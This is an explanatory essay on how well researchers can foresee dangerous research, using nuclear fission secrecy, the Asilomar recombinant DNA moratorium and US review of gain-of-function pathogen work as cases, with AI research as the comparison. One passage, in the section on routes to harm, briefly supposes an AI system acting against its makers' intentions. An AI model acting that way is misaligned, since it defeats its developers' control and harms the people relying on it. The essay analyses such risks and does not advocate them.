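# Can researchers tell in advance which AI research directions will prove dangerous?

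## What does it mean to predict that research is dangerous?

Some research gives people new means of doing harm, and some produces things that could do harm without anyone intending it. Scientists, reviewers, funders and companies therefore sometimes try to recognise dangerous work before it causes damage, and then stop it, restrict it or withhold the results. Nuclear physicists tried this around 1940 and molecular biologists in the 1970s. AI companies have done it with several of their models since 2019. Each attempt rests on a *hazard judgment*, a judgment, made before any harm could be observed, that a piece of research is or is not dangerous.

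These judgments can come very early. In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror life, meaning bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules that all known organisms use. Nobody has made such bacteria. The group feared that immune systems would not recognise them and that natural predators would not eat them. According to the US Congressional Research Service (2025), the group called for a moratorium and a public debate on whether the research should continue.

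Researchers choosing a project have to judge its dangers years before the outcome is known. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours asked experts whether people who want to reduce the risks of AI should take jobs that make AI more capable, and the experts disagreed. One of them, quoted in *Anonymous advice*, rejected the common advice to keep to the "purer" kinds of safety work, arguing that a complete solution also needs the less pure kinds, but was not very confident in this view.

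### What people judge

A *research direction* is a line of work that many projects may follow, such as building mirror cells or training AI models on human feedback. It includes individual experiments, some of which produce a finished model and many of which lead to a publication. GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview are examples of finished models, which OpenAI and Anthropic at first held back from general release. People judge the danger of directions, experiments, models and publications alike. The evidence improves as the work progresses, because a company can test a finished model, which nobody can do with a direction, but people also become less able to change the outcome.

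Peer review at AI conferences comes near the end of that path, when the experiments are usually over. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that in 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, sent 13 technically strong papers with ethical flags to a pool of advisers. They then rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the section on social impact or removed problematic data. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) followed 446 papers that drew an ethics flag at another conference, ICLR, were not accepted, and later reappeared elsewhere. In 370 of them (83%), the authors had not changed the methods and procedures that prompted the flag. The study could not count projects that authors gave up because of a flag, so the flags may have more influence than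 these figures show.

A judgment about the danger of one project may not apply to the whole research direction. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) reports on a September 2025 workshop where speakers saw few risks in mirror molecules, some of which could make stable drugs. The danger they discussed would come later in the research, from a mirror cell that copies itself. One speaker suggested that the place to stop might be a mirror ribosome, the machine a cell uses to make proteins.

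Research can also lead to harm by different routes. Someone may misuse the results, an accident such as a laboratory leak may happen, an AI system may act against its makers' intentions (misalignment), or progress may outrun the safeguards. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sorts the harms of AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and "structural" risks. It treats mistakes as the least worrying because ordinary testing works well where there is no adversary. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Neither list has a category for progress that outruns safeguards, which can cause harm even if nobody misuses a system and no system malfunctions. Critics accuse safety research itself, including RLHF, of causing harm in this way.

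### Four claims in one

Anyone who says that a direction is dangerous, and that researchers should therefore stay out of it, makes four claims at once:

- the work will succeed;
- success will enable harm;
- the harm will come by a certain time;
- the harm would not have come anyway.

Each of the four claims can be false while the others are true. Suppose a forecaster gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the ones above it are true. The chance that all four are true is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, so the prediction as a whole is more likely to be wrong than right, even though the forecaster is fairly sure at each step.

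Informed people disagree about mirror life, starting with whether it can be made. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research institute RAND, reports expert estimates that it could become a reality within a few decades. But speakers at the National Academies workshop described making even an ordinary synthetic ribosome as a significant technical challenge, and one thought that natural barriers may prevent a mirror organism that copies itself. Views at the workshop also varied on how mirror cells would fare in the wild, which bears on whether they could cause harm. There was also a complaint that much of the evidence needed to assess the threat does not exist yet.

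For AI systems, the claim that success enables harm involves several steps. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, ask whether a system can do the harmful thing at all, how well it does it, and then whether anyone uses it that way in practice. A model might write a usable phishing email and still make little difference to criminals who already have a cheaper method. Evidence about actual use is biased, since people who misuse a system try to hide it.

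The date in a prediction of danger matters because a warning without one can never be proven wrong. Part of the resistance to the mirror-life warning is about timing. The Congressional Research Service notes that some researchers doubt it is wise to call for moratoriums so far ahead of any proof that mirror life is feasible.

The *counterfactual effect* of a piece of work is the difference it made compared with what others would have done without it. If a rival laboratory would have published the same result six months later, a researcher who abstains delays it by six months. That delay may matter a great deal if a safeguard is nearly ready, but very little if nobody is working on one. A direction in a crowded field can therefore be dangerous even though no single project in it changes much. Mirror life looks like the opposite case, at least for now. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*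 reports that the scientists behind the warning do not believe anyone is actively trying to make mirror bacteria, so a laboratory that went ahead alone could make a large difference. Kalra and colleagues are less comfortable about the future because the materials are available worldwide, and some scientists may go ahead because they reject the warnings or think they can control the risks.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

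With enough time, every hazard judgment should land in one of four cells.

| | The harm follows | No such harm follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No warning** | Miss | Correct all-clear |

People issue warnings to avoid misses, but false alarms can also do harm. In 1976 the US government, fearing a swine flu epidemic after an outbreak at one army base, set out to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people had the injection, the epidemic never came, and the campaign led to some deaths, according to Hansen and Tickner in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a review for the European Environment Agency. False alarms may also reduce trust. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note on public warnings, describes the long-standing worry that people who grow sceptical of alarms stop protecting themselves. It also defines a near miss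 as an event that came without warning and could have caused harm but did not. The table has no cell for near misses, and a careless scorer would enter one as a correct all-clear.

How often a warning is right depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of all research directions that are in fact dangerous. The following numbers are invented, purely for illustration. Of 1,000 research directions, 20 are dangerous. Reviewers catch 80% of the dangerous ones, which gives 16 hits and 4 misses. They also wrongly flag 10% of the 980 harmless ones, which gives 98 false alarms. They have then flagged 114 directions, and the share of flags that are right is

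(0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.10) = 0.016 / 0.114 ≈ 14%.

So about six in seven flags are wrong, even though the reviewers are rather good. If they caught all 20 dangerous directions, still only 17% of their flags would be right. Reducing the share of safe directions they flag from 10% to 1% would alone raise that figure to 62%.

Even the original flags are informative. A flagged direction has a 14% chance of being dangerous, compared with 2% for one picked at random and under 0.5% for one the reviewers passed. That is ample reason to look more closely at all 114 flagged directions. Whether it justifies stopping them depends on how serious the danger is, since the reviewers would give up about six harmless directions for each dangerous one. That looks worthwhile to prevent a pandemic, but not to prevent spam.

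Nobody knows the real base rate or error rates for AI research, but one experiment gives an idea of how noisy the flags are. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS had two independent committees review the same 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that one committee flagged 23 papers for ethics and the other 22, with only 3 papers on both lists. Pure chance would have produced an overlap of fewer than one, so the flags were not purely random. The small overlap does not prove that the reviewers were incompetent. Most of what the imaginary panel above flags is harmless, so two panels that good, making their errors independently, would share only about a fifth of their flags. The experiment bears on danger only indirectly, because ethics flags also cover matters such as privacy and discrimination.

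### Why the record is hard to score

Several problems make it hard to fill in the table from past cases and use it to measure how well people predict which research is dangerous.

A warning that people heed may prevent the harm that would have confirmed it. The forum post *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* describes a version of this from the Covid pandemic. Its author had expected a wide gap between countries with lockdowns and countries without, but the gap was smaller because people who read about crowded hospitals stayed home even when they didn't have to. A commenter calls this error "sleepwalk bias", the habit of forecasting as if nobody will react to a visible danger. Warnings are therefore hard to score, because the predicted harm may fail to occur either because people heeded the warning or because it was baseless.

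When research stops, there is no outcome to check a prediction against. Some of the scientists who signed the mirror-life warning had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, as The Biologist reports, and several US funders have confirmed that they will not pay for such research. If everyone holds to this, nobody will learn whether mirror bacteria would have been harmless, so the warning can't be counted as either a correct prediction or a false alarm.

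Research that goes ahead without incident can reveal little about whether warnings of danger were sound. Before new particle accelerators opened at Brookhaven in the United States and at CERN near Geneva, a few experts took seriously the possibility that collisions of heavy nuclei could set off a process that would destroy the Earth. Others thought this extremely unlikely or impossible. The accelerators ran without disaster. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, says this could reflect either sound risk assessment or a lucky gamble. The outcome can't show which, because a physicist who put the chance of disaster at one in a thousand and one who put it at zero would both have expected the accelerators to run safely.

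Harm may also come late, so an entry under "no such harm" often means only that none has appeared so far. Hansen and Tickner declined to score the alarm over mobile phones and cancer because most studies at the time covered less than ten years of use, and many chronic diseases take longer than that to develop.

Finally, the well-known cases are not a random sample. The European Environment Agency's first volume on early warnings contained only misses. Its editors asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received none that they thought suitable. Hansen and Tickner later reviewed 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from a few books and articles. About a third turned out to be real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. Only four met their definition of a false alarm. They conclude that false alarms are rare compared with misses, but their collection cannot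 support a claim about rates because they did not draw it from a full list of warnings. Their definition is also strict, requiring that a regulator acted and that scientists are now highly confident the suspected risk was absent. The scare about the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism does not meet this definition because no authority restricted the vaccine. Large studies found no link, however, so it is a false alarm under the plain definition in the table above. The choice between these definitions can greatly change the number of false alarms counted.

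### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people seldom know about a technology's harms while they can still change the technology to avoid them. Early on, a technology is easy to steer, but "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences". By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (both quoted in Croy, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, 1996). Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 people could still have changed its design and use without much trouble, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. Later, when the pollution was obvious, too many other things depended on the car.

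Bengio and colleagues describe much the same problem for AI, which they call the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) offers two ways out of Collingridge's dilemma: keep regulation flexible enough to follow the evidence, or get better at predicting. Collingridge had no faith in prediction and recommended decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to correct. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but neglect much of this advice, including the advice to keep several technical options open. Croy reasonably objects that flexibility also requires prediction, because it costs money and nobody can tell how much to spend on it without some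 idea of how frequent and how bad the mistakes will be. The objection is harder to escape in the case of mirror life. Kalra and colleagues argue that the first successful experiment might also be the point at which containment becomes impossible, in which case a policy of learning from mistakes would not help.

Foresight is also better for some risks than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that most of the successes in managing environmental, health and safety risks over four decades involved harms that worked through familiar mechanisms, such as known pollutants, even where the technology was new. Risks were harder to manage when the mechanism itself was a surprise, as when chemists discovered that chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone. Basic research is prone to such surprises because it often disturbs natural processes that nobody has disturbed before. It is also unusually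 easy to control, because public funders can refuse money or impose a moratorium, and the specialists are often few enough to settle the matter among themselves.

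## How did early warnings about nuclear fission and recombinant DNA turn out?

In two cases old enough for the outcome to be known, specialists tried to restrain their own basic research before it had hurt anyone. In 1939 and 1940 a few nuclear physicists tried to keep results on uranium fission out of print. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms.

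### Szilard and the chain reaction

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, Britain's leading nuclear physicist, dismissed talk of power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled to England from the Nazis, disagreed. He reasoned that if a neutron could make an atom give off two neutrons, those could make two more atoms give off four, and so on. A lump of the right element might then release enormous energy almost at once. According to Weart's 1976 history, *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard patented the idea, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and warned it of explosives thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only among themselves.

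Leading British physicists thought Szilard's chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. He needed an element with a property that nobody had yet observed, which uranium turned out to have. In January 1939, Szilard learned in New York that neutrons can split uranium atoms, and he went to see Enrico Fermi at Columbia University about keeping further work secret. Fermi, who doubted that fission would release enough neutrons to sustain a reaction, answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the possibility was real and taking precautions.

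Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was working on fission. Joliot did not reply, and in March his team published its finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia group found the same thing independently, estimated about two neutrons per fission, and agreed to hold its papers back. Within weeks, two prominent British physicists and Niels Bohr supported the plan, though Bohr doubted it would work. The editor of the *Physical Review*, whose office handled nearly all important American physics papers, also supported it, which left only the French team outside the agreement.

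In early April Joliot cabled that he preferred to publish. He believed in open science, and he could hardly imagine everyone keeping to a pact visibly promoted only by two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group. If others published first, he might also lose the money he needed to develop nuclear power. A news report had also wrongly suggested that Americans had already announced the key result. On 22 April his team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The estimate was too high (the true figure is about 2.5), but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Germany wrote to their government about it, and a British physicist warned his own government.

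Szilard was right that a chain reaction was possible and that it could make a bomb, but his opponents had better reasons than hindsight suggests. In 1939 physicists pictured a bomb made of tons of natural uranium, and Weart notes that Joliot, Bohr and Fermi were correct to think such a weapon unlikely. The bombs of 1945 used plutonium, which nobody had discovered in 1939, and uranium-235, a rare form that nobody had then seriously thought of separating in quantity. Szilard had reached the right conclusion without knowing how the bomb would be made. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that he also could not have told the US government in 1939 that a bomb would be ready to test in six years.

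### What secrecy achieved

After war broke out, Szilard tried again with more success. In February 1940 he withheld his paper on how to build a reactor. Columbia then kept back a measurement by Fermi and Herbert Anderson showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a candidate for a *moderator*, the material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily. Louis Turner at Princeton delayed a paper predicting that reactors could produce the element later named plutonium. When two Berkeley physicists published the first step of that process in June, without seeing its connection to fission, colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists before publishing them, and within a few weeks American censorship was complete, without any government involvement.

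Weart thought the carbon measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. In January 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg overestimated how much graphite, a form of carbon, absorbs neutrons, and the Germans abandoned it for heavy water, of which they never got enough. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor programmes, gives much the same account. On this account, a single published measurement could have corrected the Germans' mistake.

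Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, went back to the German reports and concluded instead that Bothe's graphite really was bad, because it contained boron, which absorbs neutrons. They corrected the wartime absorption measurements with modern data and got 4.1 to 5.5 millibarns for the American graphites and 7.7 for Bothe's, compared with about 3.2 for pure carbon. Bothe's figure was just under the 7.8 that a German physicist had calculated as the most a reactor could tolerate. Germany had lost its imports of clean American petroleum coke in January 1940 and needed what coke it had for steel. By February 1942 the German army knew about the boron and judged purer carbon practically impossible to make.

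The Americans had also come close to giving up on graphite. Fermi's reassuring figure of 3.0 for pure carbon was almost certainly right by accident, and he ran into the same puzzling results as Bothe in the same month. The American work survived because of an exceptionally pure coke from one Pennsylvania oil company and then a top-priority order that took over the largest manufacturer's production.

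Publishing Fermi's number would probably have helped Germany less than Weart supposed. It might have started the search for boron earlier, but Werner Heisenberg had already predicted the same value in 1939, and one of his colleagues found the boron in 1941 without American help. Secrecy also kept the number from the British, who, like the Germans, dismissed carbon. Another secret may have mattered more: Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls's calculation, made in Britain in 1940, that a fairly small amount of uranium-235 would explode. Peierls, quoted in *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), said the Germans never carefully estimated the amount needed and therefore overestimated the difficulty of making a weapon.

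In the table of outcomes, Szilard's warning that fission could lead to bombs is a hit and Rutherford's dismissal is a miss. Szilard's more specific fear, of a German bomb, is hard to score as a false alarm, because secrecy may have contributed to Germany's failure to build one. Acting on that fear, Szilard also helped bring about an American bomb. In August 1939 he persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, which, according to Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, eventually led to the Manhattan Project.

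### The moratorium and Asilomar

Biologists took up such self-policing in 1974, the first time scientists had tried it since 1939, according to Time's *Doomsday*. The worry had begun with a single experiment, planned in 1971 by Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, to combine bacterial genes with those of a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, a history by a former director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH)). Robert Pollack, a microbiologist who heard of the plan, telephoned Berg to object, because *E. coli*, the bacterium that biologists used for such work, also lives in the human gut.

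*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, July 1974) asked scientists worldwide to postpone two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria, which might spread cancer or other diseases. The eleven signatories wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Everyone observed the moratorium, according to *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995), a retrospective by two of the organisers of what followed.

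About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. Alexander Capron, a law professor who spoke there, told Michigan Public (2025) that most were excited about the work ahead. *Trust in Science*, an article on gene editing, quotes Berg's later remark that scientists also feared a public debate would put "crippling restrictions" on their field. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sets out the agreement, which matched four levels of containment to the estimated risk.

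| Level | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA of bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA of bacteria that do not normally swap genes | No pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals or birds into bacteria | Gloves, negative air pressure, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
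| High | Work that could produce a severely harmful organism | Air locks, showers, treated exhaust and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, promoted the new idea of using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would matter little. Some experiments remained off limits, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. Only four or five participants voted against the provisional statement, including James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had signed the moratorium letter seven months earlier.

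The NIH issued guidelines along these lines in 1976. Biologists meeting at Falmouth in 1977 concluded that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to become a dangerous gut pathogen, and the rules were substantively looser from the end of 1978. Later research also showed that species exchange genes in nature, which removed much of the fear about crossing a natural barrier. By 1995, Berg and Singer report, most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated in the United States and good high schools taught them.

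### Was Asilomar a false alarm?

Berg and Singer write that some scientists in 1975 thought the new organisms posed no risk at all, and that "the overwhelming assessment today is that the latter view was correct". By the time they wrote, biologists had done millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) also call the fears "greatly overstated" in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, an editorial for the fiftieth anniversary.

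Precautions can hardly explain this safe record, because biologists did most of the work with few of them. Asilomar's central fear, that ordinary laboratory bacteria might become dangerous when given foreign genes, was therefore a false alarm. But not everything on the list can be called a false alarm. Imperiale and Casadevall note that the guidelines became stricter in some areas, and experiments that make dangerous pathogens worse are still in dispute.

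Defenders of Asilomar reply that the precaution imposed little burden and produced the evidence for relaxing it. The moratorium lasted about seven months. Berg and Singer add that the strict early rules helped scientists avoid restrictive national legislation, and they attribute the slow arrival of useful products to the difficulty of the experiments. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, finds that local regulation enabled the biotechnology industry around Boston rather than hindering it.

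Some scientists found the precautions on recombinant DNA burdensome. Fredrickson describes half a decade of recriminations, with court cases, town meetings and draft laws, and researchers who suddenly needed scarce high-containment laboratories. The magazine Distillations quotes one scientist who told a senator that the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous". Some of the burden has lasted. Berg and Singer complain that regulators treat crops with a precise genetic change more strictly than conventionally bred crops, whose genetic changes are unknown.

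The claim about evidence is only partly right. The conference did call for research on whether laboratory bacteria survive outside, and the meeting at Falmouth is an example of the process working as intended. But two British scientists had already presented data at Asilomar suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass its genes to other gut bacteria, and the participants had too little time to absorb them. Fredrickson also observes that the restricted experiments were the ones needed to supply the answers. The rules therefore delayed some of the evidence that eventually justified relaxing them.

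On balance the precaution still looks reasonable, because a few years of inconvenience was minor compared with a possible epidemic, and the rules did loosen. Berg and colleagues wrote in 1975 that many of the hazards might prove less serious or less probable than they suspected, which is more or less what happened. Fredrickson argues that a fair judge of the conference should ignore both the absence of disasters and the benefits that followed, since nobody there could have known of either. That is the right way to judge the decision, but judging the accuracy of the prediction requires looking at what happened.

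Other anniversary assessments criticise the conference for what it left out. Cobb (2025) points out in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that the participants did not discuss biological weapons, although the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret programme and members of its delegation were involved in it. Imperiale and Casadevall know of no documented case since then of one state attacking another with a biological agent, so the risk the conference overlooked is not known to have led to such an attack. *Taking responsibility*, an essay on Asilomar's legacy, objects to scientific self-governance itself, arguing that it preserves scientists' autonomy for a while but creates distrust in the long run.

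### How AI research differs

The groups of scientists working on fission and recombinant DNA were both small. Joliot assumed that laboratories everywhere were hunting for fission neutrons, but Weart found only one other group doing a similar experiment, at Columbia. Even so, one refusal was enough to defeat the plan for secrecy. Control of the journals worked in 1940, and in 1975 the NIH could attach its rules to research grants. AI researchers, by contrast, can post their papers online without waiting for an editor, and private companies pay for much of the most advanced work. Cobb thinks the time to debate a technology is before it becomes a commercial reality, and that for AI this time has passed. The biologists only just met that condition. Weeks before Asilomar, Berg was horrified to learn that two universities had secretly applied to patent a key technique.

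The physicists also had a clear mechanism. By the spring of 1939, much of their disagreement depended on how many neutrons each fission released, which a good laboratory could measure. The biologists had only conjectures about how harm might arise, but they could test them on one bacterial strain, E. coli K-12, and the results applied to thousands of later experiments that used it. There are several proposed ways AI could cause harm, some of which depend on what users choose to do, and no single measurement would settle whether a research direction is dangerous. Test results from one AI model are also a weaker guide to the next, which may have new capabilities.

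The three fields differ most in how well they can contain their work. A biologist can learn what a gene does without letting the bacterium out of the building, and using a strain that dies outside gives a second defence against mistakes. An AI company can keep a model on its own servers and limit who uses it, but it usually builds the model for many people to use. If it releases an *open-weight* model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, it cannot recall the copies. Fission lay in between, because the physicists could not contain the idea for long, but a reactor needed either heavy water, which was scarce, or hundreds of tons of exceptionally pure graphite. A shortage of these materials held Germany back regardless of what its scientists had read.

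## How well has review of dangerous pathogen research worked?

The main fear at Asilomar, about ordinary laboratory bacteria, faded within a few years, but the dispute over organisms that already cause disease has continued. Since 2001 it has centred on *gain-of-function research*, meaning experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties. Most of these experiments are uncontroversial. The disputed ones make pathogens more transmissible or more harmful, usually to learn which changes would make a natural strain dangerous to people.

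Such changes also happen in nature. In 1997 a mutation let the H5N1 strain of bird flu pass directly from poultry to people in Hong Kong, and the outbreak stopped only after the authorities emptied every poultry market and chicken farm. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits US agencies for Congress, gives this as an example of what researchers hope to anticipate. Someone who knew which mutations to look for might recognise the next such strain early. But identifying those mutations can mean creating a dangerous virus that could escape, and publishing information that others could misuse.

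### Mousepox and the Fink report

In 2001 a group of Australian scientists reported that they had unintentionally made the mousepox virus, a relative of smallpox, more deadly. They had altered it hoping to make mice infertile and so control mouse plagues. The altered virus killed mice from a naturally resistant strain, and many vaccinated mice as well. Biologists immediately worried that someone could do the same to smallpox.

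Nobody is known to have tried, so the case is a near miss. The project had looked like pest control. Two other Australian virologists, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, argued later that year that earlier studies had made the outcome predictable. Even if they were right, a reviewer would have needed to know those studies and connect them with a proposal about mouse fertility.

In 2004, a US National Research Council committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. The report listed seven classes of "experiments of concern", including any that would make a vaccine ineffective, help a pathogen to spread or let it infect new hosts. The committee wanted informed colleagues to discuss these experiments before anyone carried them out or published them in full, but it did not want to ban them. It also asked for a national advisory board, which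 the government then set up.

The Fink list classifies experiments by their results, so reviewers can use it in advance only if somebody expects the result. The mousepox finding belongs in the first class, but a reviewer would have put the proposal there only if they had guessed what would happen.

### The bird flu papers

The new board faced its hardest case in 2011. Two teams had each altered H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. According to the public radio station WFDD (2023), critics said the scientists had created a super flu, while defenders replied that researchers sometimes have to alter a virus to see what it might become. In December the board advised the journals *Science* and *Nature* to print the conclusions but leave out the details. Flu researchers also agreed to pause such experiments, and the pause lasted until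 January 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

In March 2012 the board reversed itself after seeing revised papers, which made clear that the virus was less deadly to ferrets than early accounts had suggested. It now judged that publication would not immediately enable misuse. It voted unanimously to support publishing one paper and twelve to six to support publishing the other. Both appeared in full that year.

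No misuse of either paper has come to light in the fourteen years since, so the board's first advice looks like a false alarm so far. The benefits are less clear. According to two of the publications GAO reviewed, the findings were significant because they identified kinds of mutation that could let H5N1 spread between people. This matters more now that H5N1 has reached American dairy cattle. Between 2024 and December 2025, authorities confirmed 41 human cases linked to commercial dairy herds. Researchers are now checking the strain for mutations that would help it spread, and the 2012 papers presumably give them some idea of what to look for. But according to two other publications in GAO's review, this kind of research has not led directly to any vaccine, drug or other means of preventing a pandemic.

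### Four cases in seven years

In October 2014 the US government stopped paying for experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. In 2017 it replaced the pause with case-by-case review under a framework called P3CO (Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight). Once a proposal had passed scientific peer review, the funding agency had to refer it to a review group at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) if the work was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". The group weighed the risks against the benefits and advised the agency.

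Review therefore depended on what an official at the funding agency "reasonably anticipated." GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) found that the framework gave no standard for interpreting that phrase, so officials could interpret it subjectively and inconsistently. GAO asked HHS to write a standard, and the department was still working on it in March 2025.

Very few proposals reached the group. In January 2023 WFDD counted three, all on influenza. ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a web page from the HHS office for emergency preparedness, now gives a total of four. The counts differ because the fourth referral came in 2024.

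| Referred | Subject | Group's decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Airborne transmission of H7N9 bird flu | Acceptable with changes | Funds released in 2019 |
| 2018 | Transmissibility of bird flu viruses in mammals | Acceptable with changes | Funds released in 2019; support ended in August 2020 |
| 2019 | A network of influenza research centres | Enhanced-pathogen part not acceptable as proposed | Agency funded only the rest |
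| 2024 | Not public | Enhanced-pathogen part not acceptable as proposed | Agency funded nothing |

The group accepted two projects with conditions, after concluding that no safer method would answer the same questions equally well. It split the third project and let the harmless part continue. But the process was slow for the two accepted projects, which had passed peer review in 2013. The 2014 pause stopped the disputed experiments, which were not funded until 2019.

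Four cases are too few to show how good the group's judgment was. The experiments it turned down have no outcome to check, and the lack of any known accident from the two projects it accepted is weak evidence. If each project had carried a 1% chance of a serious accident, there would still have been about a 98% chance that neither had one. There is also no comparison group of similar proposals that were let through without review.

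The greater uncertainty is about the proposals that never reached the group. An NIH official told WFDD that the framework concerned only "a small amount of research proposals". That may be true, but agencies would also refer few proposals if they read a vague phrase narrowly. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, because nobody has published a check on the proposals that agencies chose not to refer. Before the pandemic the group had considered only influenza research, so it had not reviewed any coronavirus experiments, which may have been the ones that most needed review.

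### What came of the research

GAO's 2026 report is the fullest official attempt to find out what this research has led to, but its evidence is thin. The auditors searched the scientific literature from 2019 to 2024 and found 11 relevant items, seven of them commentaries. They also drew on a few official and policy reports and interviewed eight experts, chosen partly for their range of views.

Seven of the eight experts said the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, although one of those seven called the advances only incremental. Four said it had helped to produce vaccines or treatments, for example by letting researchers quickly grow the COVID-19 virus to test a vaccine. The other four disagreed. One of them pointed out that even if an experiment identifies a dangerous mutation, nobody knows whether that mutation will appear in nature.

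Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a benefit. People who credit any work that added to the general understanding of a virus will find many benefits, while those who look for an approved drug that came directly from one of these experiments will find none. The answer also depends on how the research is defined. GAO included work on vaccines that spread by themselves among wild animals, designed to protect African wildlife from Ebola, because the experiments made a microbe more infectious, even though they did not make Ebola more likely to reach people.

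None of GAO's sources could identify an illness or outbreak that had definitely resulted from such research. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM), whose members include many of the scientists involved, knew of no laboratory infections from it. Seven of the eight experts still agreed that it can be dangerous. The eighth said that scientists cannot predict its risks and that people overstate them because they distrust scientists.

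COVID-19 may be the exception. One expert told GAO that gain-of-function research had caused the pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt". Another thought a laboratory accident was possible but also found other explanations plausible, including natural spread from animals. In 2024, a House subcommittee also raised the possibility of an accident. The question has not been settled, and the answer could reverse the verdict on the whole field. If an altered virus escaped from a laboratory, the warnings about this research were right and its harms far exceed any benefit its defenders have claimed. If the virus came from animals, the research has no known victims, and two studies from 2013 and 2015 would look like useful warnings because they helped to show that some bat coronaviruses can infect human cells.

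### The pause of 2025

In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federally funded research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told the White House science office to replace a 2024 policy, which was only just taking effect, with a stricter one. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, was "cautiously optimistic" about the 2024 policy. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing advocate of tighter control, gave the new order guarded support, according to his employer at the time, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

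Officials disagreed about what the order covered. Staff at NIH's institute for infectious diseases listed projects that might meet the definition, then removed those they judged did not. NIH's leadership called this inappropriate and ordered a pause for the full list, according to an agency statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis and HIV research, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis. NIH's deputy director listed 172 more for possible suspension in a letter.

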